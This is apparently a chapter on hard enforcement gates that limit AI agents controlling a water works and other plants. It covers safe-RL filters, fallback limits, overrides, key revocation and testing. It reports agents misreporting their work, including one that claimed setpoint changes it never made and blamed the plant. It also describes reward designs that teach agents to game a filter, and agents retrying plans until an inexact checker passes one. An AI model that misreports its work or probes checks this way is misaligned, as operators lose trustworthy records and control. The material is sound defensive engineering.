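Some agents are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually shifts towards actions that earn more. Engineers can train such an agent in a simulator with the gate included from the start, or add the gate after training. If they add it afterwards, the agent will have learned to rely on actions that the gate refuses.

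Many researchers believed that a filter during training would make the final agent worse. Oh and colleagues prove that it need not. In their model, a filter receives every proposed action and either passes it or replaces it with a safe one. Under the right conditions, any learning method that would normally converge still does so with the filter in place, the plant stays safe throughout training, and the best agent behind the filter earns as much as the best possible safe agent. The conditions are strict:

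1. The filter is perfect. It replaces an action only if that action would leave the largest set of states in which safety can be maintained.
2. Training starts inside that set.
3. The plant, the rewards and the filter do not change over time, and the rewards are bounded.
4. The reward depends on the action that the plant carries out, and not on the one the agent proposed.
5. The same filter stays in place after training.

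The tests used a simulated car with two tasks, reaching a goal and circling a track, and ran each method five times. One filter checked that the car could still stop safely after each proposed action, and it allowed no violations. A second filter used a neural network to estimate safety. It allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred with two standard training methods that had no filter. With either filter, the agents performed as well as those methods or better.

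The gate at the water works doesn't meet the first condition, because it rejects a dose of 15 mg/L even for a few minutes, when that would do no harm. This may reduce the agent's performance. The third condition also fails each time the key holders sign new limits. An agent trained under record 7, which allowed 18 mg/L, would keep requesting doses that record 8 forbids. The waiting time and the cumulative limit also depend on earlier commands, so the agent needs to see how much of each allowance is left. Otherwise, the same request will seem to succeed and fail at random.

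The fourth condition, on scoring, is the easiest to get wrong. Suppose the reward is the kilograms of caustic soda saved per day compared with a dose of 10 mg/L. The table compares two requests and leaves out the step limit.

| What earns the reward | Asks for 6 mg/L | Asks for 0, gate alters it to 6 | Asks for 0, gate refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proposed dose | 96 | 240 | 240 |
| The executed dose | 96 | 96 | 0 |
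| The executed dose, minus 10 points for each mg/L outside the range | 96 | 36 | −60 |

Scoring proposals teaches the agent to request nothing. Scoring the executed dose removes that incentive, but if the gate alters commands, the agent has no reason to prefer 6 to 0. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this problem "action aliasing", where different unsafe proposals become the same safe action and earn the same reward, however far from safe they were. Building the filter into the agent doesn't solve the problem, because the learning signal loses the component that would move the proposal back towards the limit.

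Penalising the agent when the filter corrects it restores the difference. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) lists earlier work that subtracted from the reward either a constant or an amount proportional to the correction. With the proportional penalty in the table, the agent also learns that asking for 5 is closer to acceptable than asking for 0. Agents trained behind a filter often need fewer trials, since none of them reach unsafe states.

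Most language-model agents don't learn on the plant in this way, but their developers still choose prompts and models by comparing results. If those results come from the agent's own reports, the developers are scoring what the agent proposed.

### Fourteen runs on a Korean plant

Joo and Kim's experiment shows how agents behave behind a gate they were not trained with. In each run on their air-drying plant, the agent had a goal for the air in a test chamber and had to discover the one permitted setpoint from refusals.

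| | Dew-point task | Temperature task |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Raise the dew point of the air leaving the chamber to between −24 and −21 °C | Raise the chamber temperature by 0.6 °C, with 0.3 to 0.9 °C counting as success |
| Permitted setpoint | Humidity, 3 to 7 percent | Supply-air temperature, 15 to 21 °C |
| Runs that reached the target band | 8 of 8, after 15 to 21 minutes | 4 of 6, after 57 to 65 minutes |

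The two failures don't show much about the agents' ability. Both runs began after other people's daytime experiments had left the chamber unusually warm. In one, the agent sent no command for three hours. In the other, it reached the cumulative limit and kept asking for more until the test program stopped the run after 41 minutes.

The safety layer refused 25 commands, nine of which exceeded the cumulative limit. The goal itself may explain some of those nine. The limit allowed the supply air to change by 3 °C, which warms the chamber by only about 0.5 °C. That is within the target band but short of the 0.6 °C the agents were instructed to achieve, so an agent that took the goal literally had a reason to keep trying to raise the temperature.

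Knowledge of the plant probably explains many of the other refusals, including the 11 for the chilled-water setpoint. In a separate test on recorded data, models given a 45,000-character description of the plant avoided the most tempting mistake in 80.2 percent of trials, up from 60.5 percent. Joo and Kim conclude that an agent will try every setpoint that its knowledge connects to its goal. The gate may therefore be more important when the agent is better informed.

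The agents' reports were unreliable in every setting. With GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, between 24 and 68 percent of the factual claims in each run were unsupported by the data the agent had just seen. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the share was 4 to 19 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the main judge of these claims. That alone would be a serious weakness, but a second judge from another company ranked the runs in almost the same order. One agent reported changes it had never made, twice noticed that the setpoint was still at its old value, and blamed the plant for the discrepancy.

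Including current readings in every prompt and asking again when an answer came without a tool call lowered the unsupported share from 47–59 percent to 31–38 percent in comparable runs, which is still far too high for an operating record.

The agent never received its limits in advance in any run, so the experiment can't show how many refusals advance notice would prevent. Other results from the same plant suggest putting the limits in the agent's prompt. Agents used operating lessons when the text was in their prompt, but when the same lessons were available through a search tool, they called it in only 4 of 80 diagnosis trials. At the water works, a program therefore copies the limits from the signed record into the agent's prompt. The gate never reads that copy, so changing it doesn't affect what the gate allows.

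### Replanning after a refusal

An agent whose command is refused usually tries something else, and some designs depend on this. In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) use several language-model agents to recover a chemical process from faults. One agent plans a return to normal operation and another turns the plan into commands. A simulator runs the commands, and a fixed program checks the result against interlocks, operating limits and the physics of the process. If the plan fails, the agents receive the reasons and try again. If they find no acceptable plan within a set time, a conventional safety system takes over. Vyas and colleagues report that small language models produced valid recoveries within the available time on two simulated processes.

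*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar loop for agents in general. The first layer checks a plan against the user's intent and the rules, the second checks whether current conditions permit it, and the third controls the movement. If the second or third layer detects a violation, the first produces a new plan. This position paper gives reasons for the design but does not test it.

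Repeated attempts make an unsafe plan more likely to pass an inexact check. Suppose a simulator wrongly approves one unsafe plan in a hundred. If the errors are independent, an agent that submits 20 different unsafe plans has an 18 percent chance of getting at least one through. This can happen without intent, because the agent simply tries plans until one passes. The gate's range check doesn't have this weakness, since comparing 30 with 14 gives the same answer every time. But repeated attempts can still uncover a missing condition, such as the bypass.

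The planner and the checker can also share a mistake. If both use a simulator that has the wrong tank volume, the agent will produce plans that work only in the simulator, and the checker will approve them. The final comparison should use measurements from the plant wherever possible.

The works lets the agent replan, within bounds. Each new command goes through every check again, and earlier refusals don't count towards approval. Refused commands use none of the day's allowance, so an honest agent loses nothing by asking. After five refusals in a row, the gate stops processing the agent's commands until an operator has read the log. By then, either the agent has misunderstood something or somebody is misleading it, and a sixth attempt is unlikely to help. Joo and Kim used the same number as the cutoff for their runs.

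### Agents that help to draft the limits

After a year of dosing, the agent can interpret the plant's data better than most of the staff, so the engineers may want its help with the next limit record. But its own behaviour has shaped those data. If it has kept the dose at 6 mg/L for most of the year, the log contains little evidence about what happens at 12 mg/L. A draft based on "normal operation" might propose a range of 5 to 8 mg/L, and the log would contain no evidence against that range even if it was damaging the pipes, because such damage takes years to appear.

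Bensalem and colleagues propose that the top layer of their system derive numerical limits, such as maximum speeds and forces, from users' roles and written rules. They also list the automatic translation of informal intentions and policies into checkable rules as an unsolved problem. The translated rules can look complete but omit an important condition.

A proposal to tighten a limit needs as much scrutiny as one to loosen it. Lowering the maximum from 14 to 11 mg/L would leave the chemists too little room when the raw water turns acidic. The engineers therefore calculate every limit themselves from the hazards and the instrument errors, using data from before the agent took over as well as the agent's log.

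The agent is more useful for finding gaps in the draft. The engineers can set up a separate copy of the agent that has no savings target and no connection to the plant. They give it the proposed limits and a description of the equipment, then ask for a sequence of permitted commands that would leave too much or too little caustic soda in the town's water. If the copy suggests opening the bypass at 6 mg/L, it has found a missing condition before anyone signs the record, and an engineer can confirm this with one multiplication.

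## Handling faults, emergencies and changes to the limits

The key holders renew the limit record once a year. Between renewals, a power supply may fail, a cable may break or somebody may lose a key. The engineers have to decide in advance what the gate should do in each case, because if it happens at night there may be nobody on site to ask.

### Why refusing everything can be unsafe

A computer system that cannot check a request usually refuses it. At the water works, refusing a command leaves the last setpoint in force. If the agent had lowered the dose to 6 mg/L just before the gate failed, the town would keep getting 6 mg/L, even if the raw water then turned acidic. Stopping the pump would be worse, because the outlet would fall below the minimum after 15 minutes starting from 10 mg/L, or after 25 minutes starting from 14 mg/L.

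Some processes need attention much sooner. Making PVC plastic releases heat, so a reactor that loses cooling can run out of control. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Vinyl Chloride Monomer Explosion* (2007) describes the procedure for high pressure at a plant in Illinois, where operators had to increase the cooling, add a chemical that slows the reaction and vent gas by hand. A gate that blocked all three commands because its record had expired could cause the accident it was meant to prevent. For a gas burner, however, closing the fuel valve is nearly always right, because unburnt gas collects within seconds.

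### Six faults at the water works

The engineers store *fallback limits* in the gate, which it uses when it has no valid current record. These limits allow doses from 9 to 11 mg/L and keep the other rules of record 8. A technician can change them only at the cabinet, using the switch that also protects the public keys. If the dose is outside the fallback range when the limits take effect, the gate moves it into the range in steps of 1 mg/L every ten minutes.

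The table compares five possible responses to each fault.

| Fault | Keep the last valid limits | Use the fallback limits | Freeze the setpoint | Hand over to an operator | Trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new record has an invalid signature | Yes | No, or anyone could impose them by sending a bad file | No, for the same reason | Alarm only | No |
| The record has expired | No, or an intruder who blocks new records could keep old limits in force | Yes | No, the agent can still work between 9 and 11 mg/L | Alarm from 60 days before | No |
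| The gate has failed | Impossible, since nothing applies them | The PLC sets a fixed 10 mg/L | For the first 30 seconds | Yes, at the cabinet | No, the PLC can still dose |
| The gate has lost contact with SCADA | Yes, though no commands arrive | The gate returns the dose to 10 mg/L after an hour | For the first hour | Yes, if the fault lasts | No |
| The flow meters disagree | No, they assume a correct flow | No, 10 mg/L is also wrong if the flow is false | Yes | Yes, a technician tests the meters | Only if the outlet reaches 16 mg/L |
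| Somebody may have stolen a key | Yes, if one key is missing | Yes, if two are missing and the active record is unfamiliar | No, the keys do not send commands | A technician replaces the key | No |

An invalid signature on a new file does not affect the validity of record 8, so the gate keeps using record 8. If record 8 fails the check when the gate restarts, the gate has no valid record and uses the fallback limits.

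Expiry is less clear-cut, because limits rarely become wrong overnight. The fallback range could also do harm if the record expired in spring, when the chemists might need 13 mg/L, so the works sets its expiry dates in autumn.

The PLC detects a failed gate by monitoring its *heartbeat*, a short message that the gate sends every second. After 30 seconds without one, the PLC changes the dose to 10 mg/L, but only in normal production, so it never starts the pump while a technician has the pipe open. The part of the gate's program that checks commands also sends the heartbeat. If a separate part sent it, the heartbeat could continue after the checks had stopped. The engineers also avoid network devices that connect their two ports to each other when they lose power. Such devices keep an office online during a fault, but at the works they would open a path to the PLC that bypasses the gate's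 checks.

If the gate loses contact with SCADA, it waits an hour before changing anything, because most outages are short. After an hour, the agent's last dose may no longer suit the water, so the gate resets the dose to 10.

When the flow meters disagree, the PLC freezes the dose and calculates the pump rate from the middle of the three flow readings. Freezing the pump rate instead would let the dose rise whenever the flow fell.

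None of the six faults requires a trip by itself, but the separate trip system still acts if one of them leads to an overdose.

### Fallback values on power networks

Electricity networks already send changing limits to equipment in people's homes, over connections that use certificates to identify both ends. The certificates protect the connection rather than a stored file like the one signed by the key holders at the water works, but the same problem arises when contact fails.

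In South Australia, rooftop solar panels sometimes produce more power than the whole state uses. Customers there can accept a low fixed limit on the power they export or a flexible limit updated by the network company, SA Power Networks. The flexible limit ranges from a minimum of 0 or 1.5 kW, depending on location, to a maximum of 10 kW per phase, according to the company's *For Solar Retailers and Installers*. If a system loses contact for an extended period, it restricts its exports to 1.5 kW until it receives a valid limit, according to the South Australian Department for Energy and Mining's *Questions and answers for industry*. By October 2025, SA Power Networks had approved 27,000 customers for flexible exports, and 95 percent of those offered the choice had taken it (SA Power Networks, 2025).

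Tests in the neighbouring state of Queensland show how such a fallback can go wrong. *Learnings from CSIP-AUS Testing for Dynamic Connections* (Bletchly, 2025) describes a laboratory system in which the utility's server sent limits through a cloud service and a gateway device to the *inverter*, which converts the panels' output for the grid. Each part of the chain had its own fallback, and these did not match. When the internet connection failed, exports dropped to the minimum at once instead of ramping down. When the inverter lost contact with the gateway, it cut exports to zero, although the customer's agreement guaranteed 1.5 kW.

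A sudden drop in exports matters when many homes share a server. If 27,000 homes each cut their exports from 5 kW to 1.5 kW at the same time, the grid would lose 95 MW, about 6 percent of South Australia's average demand.

In August 2024, the Queensland utility also lowered real customers' limits for 15 minutes and checked their meters. Of the sites with flexible limits that were communicating with the server, 43 percent exported more than they should have. So did 76 percent of unregistered sites, which should have been at their fallback value. A fallback value entered in a settings menu is therefore weak evidence of what the equipment will do. Bletchly reports that the utility set up a team to deal with faulty installations. The newer test procedures also cover the equipment's physical response and loss of communication.

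Germany limits consumption instead. Under section 14a of its energy law, network operators may temporarily reduce the power to newly connected heat pumps, car chargers and similar devices that draw more than 4.2 kW, but in return must connect such devices without delay. A limit of zero would protect the cables better, but the regulator, Bundesnetzagentur (2023), set the minimum at 4.2 kW per device so that a heat pump keeps running and most cars can charge enough in two hours for a 50-kilometre drive.

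The German system often loses contact. *Zuverlässigkeitsanalyse der Prozesskette für eine netzorientierte Steuerung nach §14a EnWG* (Weitzel, Echternacht and colleagues, 2026) analysed a year of readings from about 300 smart meters in northern Germany. Meters on the mobile network delivered 87.5 percent of their readings, and those that sent data over power lines delivered 78.3 percent. For 3.7 percent of the time, no readings arrived from any meter, sometimes for hours, which points to a fault in a central system they all used.

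Too few homes had received commands for the researchers to measure how reliably commands get through, so they combined the meter results with contract figures and expert estimates. Multiplying their figures gives about an 81 percent chance that a command sent over the mobile network takes effect, or 69 percent if it also passes through a home's energy manager. As one fallback, they consider reducing every device's power in advance, which protects the cables but also restricts customers whose street had no overload.

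Manufacturers build the fallback into the device. KOSTAL's *Smart Grid power limitation* describes a meter that displays the time since the last heartbeat, the power limit it will apply if the connection fails, and how long that limit will last. Bender, which makes controllers for car chargers, lets the installer set a minimum time in the fallback state so that a poor connection doesn't switch the charger back and forth. The gate at the water works similarly stays at its fallback dose until contact has been stable for ten minutes.

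### A protection that acted on false data

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth, suddenly pitched nose-down at 37,000 feet without any command from the pilots. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), traces the dive to the way the flight computers handled a faulty sensor unit.

Three units measured the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If it grows too large, the wing stalls, so the computers push the nose down to reduce it. They normally used the average from units 1 and 2 and checked all three against one another. If unit 1 or 2 differed from the others, the computers used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. On this flight, unit 1 was sending spikes, which are brief false values. The method could not handle spikes 1.2 seconds apart, and the computers responded to a stall that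 was not happening.

The command lasted less than two seconds but threw almost everyone without a seat belt against the ceiling. It injured at least 119 of the 315 people on board, 12 of them seriously. A weaker pitch-down followed less than three minutes later. The other two units worked normally throughout.

The design had been through peer review, a safety assessment and simulations, none of which revealed the flaw. The ATSB knew of no other such case in 28 million flight hours, and the failure rate was within what the certification rules allowed. Airbus later redesigned the method.

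The water works accepts a rejected flow meter again only after it has agreed with the other two instruments for ten minutes. If the works instead ignored a jump, used the previous value for ten seconds and then trusted the meter again, it would repeat the mistake, because it would accept bad readings from a meter that jumped every ten seconds. When the instruments disagree, the gate holds the dose and calls a technician, which does little harm if the alarm is false. This mild response is possible because the tank gives the works more time than a pilot has in a stall.

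The trip has to act more forcefully, so a false reading does more harm. If its only sensor sticks at 16 mg/L, the valve closes and the town's water is underdosed about 15 minutes later. For this reason, many plants fit three trip sensors and shut down only when two agree.

### What the equipment's replies leave open

All these responses assume that the gate has accurate information about what the equipment is doing, but a September 2026 study shows that a machine's reply may reveal little about this. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026) let Claude models write and run the programs of a sputtering machine, which builds mirrors from layers a few nanometres thick in a vacuum chamber. The agent succeeded after two corrections, with a layer spacing within 0.8 percent of the target. The work also exposed 16 defects in the machine,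 its software and the related records.

The control software returned "accepted" as soon as it received a command. If an interlock then blocked the action, the refusal appeared only in an event log. In one case the software accepted a badly formed command, discarded it and logged nothing, so the sender believed that a power supply was on when it was off. The sender has to check the machine's state after every command, but the readings can be out of date. In the first run, out-of-date readings kept the agent from detecting that the power supplies were delivering no voltage.

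If the connection dropped before the machine replied to a command, the software couldn't tell whether the machine had carried it out. After reconnecting, the software therefore repeated only requests to read data, never commands. Reading back the setpoint shows whether a command to set a dose took effect, but a command such as "open the valve for five seconds" leaves no setpoint to check. Engineers should avoid such commands where they can.

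Stopping also took time, because an abort started a shutdown that lasted about 30 seconds. The reply to the abort came back long before the machine was safe. If the program had opened a message box for the operator, the shutdown could stall until somebody closed the box. At the water works, 30 seconds of dosing at 30 mg/L would raise the outlet only from 10 to 10.3 mg/L. On a generator like the one in the Aurora test, the damage would be done before the abort began to work.

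Pausing was no safer, because nobody had defined what the machine should do while paused. When a fault paused the program, the valves stayed open and gas kept flowing. A "freeze" command is complete only if engineers have specified what state every valve and pump should be in.

The long list of defects is fairly credible because Penkov, who owns the company that sells the control software, would have reason to play them down. The team did not test the machine's safety layer against deliberate attacks.

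### The bypass at Illiopolis

On the night of 23 April 2004, an explosion killed five workers and destroyed most of the reactor building at Formosa Plastics' PVC plant in Illiopolis, Illinois. An interlock should have prevented it by keeping each reactor's bottom valve shut whenever the pressure inside was above 10 pounds per square inch (psi).

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board had to reconstruct the event from the wreckage and interviews, because the operator was among the dead. The operator was probably cleaning reactor D306 and went downstairs to drain it, but walked to D310, which stood in the same position in another group of four reactors. D310 was in the middle of a batch, at about 70 psi, and the valve would not open. The operator probably took this for a fault, connected an emergency air hose directly to the valve and opened it. About 15,000 pounds of flammable vinyl chloride escaped.

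The plant's former owner, Borden Chemical, had fitted the hose because operators needed a way to bypass the interlock in an emergency. If a reactor overheated, they were supposed to connect it to an empty reactor by opening its bottom valve. The interlock held that valve shut at the pressure at which they needed to open it.

The rules required a supervisor to authorise the bypass, but not to be present. Anyone could reach the hose, and using it set off no alarm. Operators downstairs did not normally carry radios. After buying the plant in 2002, Formosa had also removed the group leaders who had been available to answer such questions.

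A 1992 hazard review had recommended that a supervisor witness every bypass and that a system with a supervisor's key replace the hose, but neither happened. In February 2004, another operator used the hose without permission and emptied the wrong reactor. Formosa retrained its staff and set 1 April as the deadline for a new design, but the people responsible could not agree on one. Formosa could have locked up the hoses in the meantime at very little cost. The explosion came 22 days after the deadline.

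Requiring two keys does not solve the problem if one person can hold both. At Formosa's plant in Delaware City, each bottom valve had two locks, with one key for the cleaning operator and one for the control room. In May 2005 the control room operator handed the second key to the cleaning operator, who went to the wrong reactor and opened both locks.

### An override for the water works

The works also needs an override, because its limits can slow down a necessary change. Suppose the agent has kept the dose at 6 mg/L to save money when a storm turns the raw water acidic. Under record 8, the dose can rise by only 1 mg/L every ten minutes, so the outlet takes 62 minutes to reach 10 mg/L. If the dose could change immediately to 14 mg/L, the outlet would take 21 minutes.

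The engineers design the override around the failures at Illiopolis and Delaware City:

- **Physical presence.** The override works only from a panel at the cabinet. No network message can start it, so an intruder or the agent cannot do so either.
- **Two people.** Each turns a spring-loaded key switch and holds it while the other does the same. The switches are four metres apart, so one person with both keys cannot operate them.
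- **Short duration.** It lasts 30 minutes, and extending it requires both people again.
- **Its own limits.** It suspends the limits on step size, waiting time and cumulative change, but the dose still cannot exceed 14 mg/L. The gate refuses all commands from the agent in the meantime.
- **Automatic return.** When the time is up, the gate applies record 8 again. If the override has raised the dose above the 13 mg/L that the cumulative limit would have allowed, the gate lowers it to 13.
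- **Visibility.** A lamp flashes at the works, an alarm sounds in the control room, and the gate logs both keys and every change.

The override protects against forged commands, but an agent that relied on a false laboratory result could still send the operators an urgent, well-written request to use it. The two people therefore check the acidity meter on the raw water pipe before they turn their keys.

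Anyone can stop the pump by pressing its red stop button. The button is needed because the gate would refuse a dose of zero sent from SCADA, and nobody should have to look for a colleague with a key while caustic soda is spraying from a split hose. An accidental press does limited harm, because the operators have at least 15 minutes to restart the pump if the outlet was at 10 mg/L or above.

Frequent overrides suggest that the record doesn't cover a situation it should, as was true of the interlock at Illiopolis. The water works reviews the limit after a third override within three months.

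### Changing a limit

Suppose the chemists want a maximum of 15 mg/L next spring. The request goes through the following steps:

1. A chemist writes down the tag, the old and new values, the reason, the evidence and the date on which the change should end. The agent may submit a proposal in the same form.
2. An engineer who did not write the proposal recalculates the limit from the hazard. With the present instruments, errors alone could cause a trip at any setpoint above 14.3 mg/L, so the engineer rejects 15. If the works first buys a flow meter accurate to 2 percent and a trip sensor accurate to 0.2 mg/L, the figure becomes 15.8/(1.02 × 1.03), or just over 15.
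3. An operator and a maintenance technician look for side effects on alarms, fallback limits, the override and the other tags.
4. Two key holders, at least one of them with no stake in the chemical budget, check the values and sign record 9.
5. A technician fits and tests the new instruments, and only then does anyone load the record.
6. The chief engineer checks the gate's receipt and confirms that the agent's prompt and the operators' screens show the new limit.
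7. After a month, the engineer from step 2 reads the log to see whether the change did what the chemist expected.

If the higher maximum is only for the spring, the holders sign two records on the same day. Record 9 allows 15 mg/L and expires on 31 May, and record 10 restores the old values without needing new approval then. If nobody loads record 10, the gate uses the fallback limits from 1 June, so the agent's limits are too strict rather than too loose.

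The same review should cover changes that don't alter any number in the record. US safety rules require chemical plants to assess changes to hazardous processes, and industry guidance has extended this to staffing since 1989. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that Formosa removed the group leaders at Illiopolis without any such assessment. If the water works cut its night shift to one person, nobody could use the two-person override at night, but the signed file would stay the same.

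### Withdrawing a record or a key

Nobody can recall a signed file, since copies may exist anywhere. The works instead revokes record 8 by loading record 9, and the version counter then prevents record 8 from being loaded again. An offline gate keeps applying record 8, so the chief engineer treats the revocation as complete only when the gate has returned a receipt for record 9. If no receipt arrives, a technician drives to the gate with record 9. If everyone overlooks the missing receipt, record 8's expiry date limits the damage.

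When a technician replaces a stolen key, the order of the steps matters. Suppose holders A and B signed record 8 and somebody steals A's key. If the technician deletes A's public key from the gate first, record 8 will have only one valid signature, and at the next restart the gate will reject it and use the fallback limits. To avoid this, holders B and C first sign a new record, record 9, with the same values. The technician loads record 9 and then replaces A's old public key with a new one.

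A thief with two keys can sign any limit for all forty of the utility's works. Two technicians who each visit four works a day need five days to replace the keys everywhere. To protect the works until then, any one holder can sign a *stop order*, which makes a gate refuse new records for seven days. The order contains the hash of the last record the holders know to be genuine, and a gate with any other record switches to the fallback limits. A technician at the cabinet can still load a record and cancel the order.

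A thief with one stolen key could also misuse the stop order by sending every gate an order with a false hash, which would hold all forty works to their fallback limits. The utility accepts this risk because a week at 9 to 11 mg/L is a much smaller problem than a forged record that allows 30 mg/L. Each key can issue only one stop order per gate until a technician resets it, so the thief cannot extend the week remotely.

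### How limits become too wide

The procedure can work as designed and still produce bad limits, because the reasons for widening a limit are easier to see than the reasons for keeping it. The log records every refused command, and a manager can estimate what each one cost, but there is no record of the pipe damage that a limit prevented.

At the water works, there is pressure to lower the minimum dose of caustic soda, because cutting it from 6 to 5.5 mg/L saves 12 kg a day. If a few months pass without trouble, somebody will propose 5, and later 4.5, each time arguing that the last reduction did no harm. Pipes corrode too slowly for a few months without trouble to be evidence of that. At 4.5 mg/L, the minimum would be a quarter below the value the engineers derived, although no single approved change had exceeded 0.5 mg/L.

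The engineer who reviews a proposal therefore compares it with the original hazard calculation, not the current record. If the calculation gives 6, a proposal for 5.5 needs new evidence about the pipes, such as lead measurements at customers' taps. Each year the engineer also receives a list of every limit that has changed, with the direction of each change and who requested it. If all the changes went the same way, the works has probably been adjusting its limits to suit the budget.

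## Testing the enforcement and judging the safety claim

Before the agent takes over the dosing, the utility asks an outside assessor whether the gate does what its engineers say. To answer, the assessor needs results from tests that the gate could have failed, not just a list of its features.

### Checking the gate's logic

The part of the gate that applies the limits is small enough to test completely. Its answer depends on the current setpoint s, the requested value v, the wait t in seconds and the day's counted increases U. Suppose s runs from 0 to 300, the most the pump can deliver at full flow, v takes all 65,536 values a 16-bit register can hold, t runs from 0 to 600, and U runs from 0 to 100. That makes about 1.2 trillion combinations, which a computer can test in under three and a half hours at 100 million a second.

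The tester also needs the right answer for each combination. Taking it from the gate's own formula would prove only that the program copies the formula, so the assessor writes down separately what the engineers intended. One of these statements is "the daily allowance never blocks a reduction", and the gate fails it. Its last condition is

U + max(0, v − max(s, 100)) ≤ 30,

which works only while U is 30 or less. The two-person override can raise the dose from 10 to 14 mg/L, which makes U 40. When the override ends, the gate lowers the dose to 13. If the agent then asks for 12, the sum is still 40 and the gate refuses, so the dose stays at 13 mg/L until the next day. The engineers correct this by applying the condition only when v is above both s and 100.

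A test covers only the values somebody chose, even if it runs a trillion cases. This test stops at t = 600 because longer waits should make no difference. But if the program counts seconds in 16 bits, the count returns to zero after 65,536 seconds, about 18 hours, and the gate then rejects good commands for ten minutes. A proof can cover every value of t, because the proving software treats t as an unknown and searches for any value that breaks the rule.

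*Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a gate for AI systems in general, with CBMC and KLEE for exhaustive testing and Coq and Isabelle for proofs. It restricts the decision logic to functions that store nothing, so the same inputs always give the same answer. The water works can do the same if separate code keeps the clock and the daily total and passes them to the decision logic. That code and the code that reads messages need their own tests. A 60-byte message has too many possible values to try them all, so testers send millions of malformed messages and check that the gate refuses each one.

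### Faults, alternate paths and false refusals

Fault injection means causing faults on purpose to see how the equipment responds. The hardest case is a power cut after the gate stores a new record but before it raises the version counter. If that gap lasts 20 milliseconds in a two-second loading procedure, a randomly timed cut has a 1 percent chance of hitting it. Testers would need about 300 cuts for a 95 percent chance of hitting it at least once. It is quicker for them to build a test version of the software that pauses at each step so they can cut the power.

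To look for alternate paths, testers trace the cables, plug a laptop into every network socket, log in to every account the agent can reach, and try to write 300 to register 40. Before these attempts, they close the caustic line and run the pump on plain water, in case one succeeds. A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence than a refused command, because it covers only the routes the testers tried. The utility can widen the search by giving a copy of the agent a duplicate of the control network and asking it to change the pump's setting.

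A gate that refused everything would pass most of these tests, so the assessor also measures false refusals. An engineer marks which of the operators' past dose changes were legitimate, and the gate has to pass those. If it passes all n legitimate commands, its true rate of false refusals is probably below 3/n, the same reasoning that put the ion-trap filter's rate below 0.5 percent. Reaching that bound takes 600 legitimate commands, or a month of data from an agent that sends 20 a day. Even at 0.5 percent, the gate would wrongly refuse about 36 of that agent's commands a year. The total number of refusals doesn't measure false refusals, since most refusals at the Korean air-drying plant followed the rules as written.

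### From logging to blocking

The works brings the gate into service in stages:

1. On a workbench, the gate controls a simulated PLC and pump.
2. At the works, it logs the commands it would refuse but blocks nothing. Operators set the dose, and the agent only records what it would have requested.
3. The gate starts blocking, still with operators in charge.
4. The agent sets the dose, between 9 and 11 mg/L.
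5. The agent gets the full range of record 8.

The engineers move to the next stage when they can explain every refusal and have found no command that the gate should have refused but didn't. At stage 2, if an operator makes a change that the gate would have refused, the real dose no longer matches the dose the gate would have kept, so the gate's later step-size checks may be wrong. The engineers therefore restart the comparison after each such change. They also can't see at stage 2 how the agent reacts to a refusal, which is one reason the range at stage 4 is narrow.

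The logging mode is dangerous because anyone who can switch the gate back to it can remove every limit at once. The works therefore uses a separate, signed version of the software for logging. When a technician installs the blocking version, the gate's software counter goes up, and the gate will not accept the logging version again.

The assessor's tests include the following.

| Test | Expected result | Sign of failure |
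|---|---|---|
| With the dose at 13.5 mg/L, ask for 14.0 and, in a separate run, 14.1 | The gate passes 14.0 and refuses 14.1 | It gives both the same answer |
| Send an exact copy of a command that passed an hour ago | The gate refuses it as a repeat | The dose changes |
| Load record 7 | The gate refuses it, and the receipt still names record 8 | The receipt names record 7 |
| Load a record that one key holder has signed twice | The gate refuses it and keeps record 8 | It loads the record or changes to the fallback limits |
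| Cut the power after the gate stores record 9 and before it raises the counter | The gate restarts with record 8 | It restarts with record 9 or with none |
| Stop the part of the gate's program that checks commands | After 30 seconds, the PLC changes the dose to 10 mg/L | The heartbeat continues |
| With the dose at 10 mg/L, make one of the three flow instruments report 400 m³/h at full flow | The pump stays at 10 kg/h and an alarm calls a technician | The pump slows to 4 kg/h |
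| Write 300 to register 40 from every socket and account | The PLC sends no reply | The PLC replies, even with an error |
| End an override at 14 mg/L, wait ten minutes after the gate lowers the dose to 13, and ask for 12 | The gate passes the command | It refuses |
| Put the trip's sensor in a 16 mg/L solution with the gate switched off | The caustic valve closes | The valve stays open |
| Replay a year of the operators' dose changes | The gate refuses only those that the engineers marked as wrong | It refuses a legitimate change |

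An error reply from the PLC counts as a failure because it shows that a message reached the PLC. The PLC may have rejected only the message's format, and the next attempt may be formatted correctly.

### The Governable AI proof

Testing can reveal flaws, but it can't rule them out for the system as a whole. *Governable AI* claims to rule them out, even against an AI with "infinite intelligence" that wants to cause a catastrophe. By definition, this AI knows the system's full design and source code, can find every vulnerability, and can work out the best attack. The paper's proposed defence closely resembles the gate at the water works. People sign the rules with hardware keys, a small module checks or corrects each command, and a security chip lets the controller start only signed software.

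The proof rests on the premises below.

| Premise | What the paper assumes | What would break it at the water works |
|---|---|---|
| Separate devices | The AI and the equipment it controls run on different hardware | A shared password that lets the agent run code on the gate |
| No physical attack | Attacks come only through software and networks | An intruder at the cabinet, or a technician whom the agent has deceived |
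| Adequate rules | People can write rules that prevent serious harm if something enforces them | A signed maximum of 41 mg/L, or no rule for the bypass |
| Sound cryptography | Nobody can forge a signature or find two files with the same hash | A faster way to factor large numbers |
| Trusted boot | The controller loads only software and rules with valid signatures | A stolen manufacturer's key |
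| Faultless module | The enforcement program does exactly what its specification requires | The error in the cumulative limit, or a flaw in the code that reads messages |

Let q be the adequate set of rules, and let rectify(c, q, s) be the command that the specification gives when the AI sends c in state s. The premise about rules is that, for every c and s,

rectify(c, q, s) ∈ Acceptable(s).

The proof then takes nine short steps. Because the signatures are sound, the program and rules in use are the ones people signed, and because the module is faultless, the program computes `rectify`. Every command that reaches the equipment is therefore acceptable.

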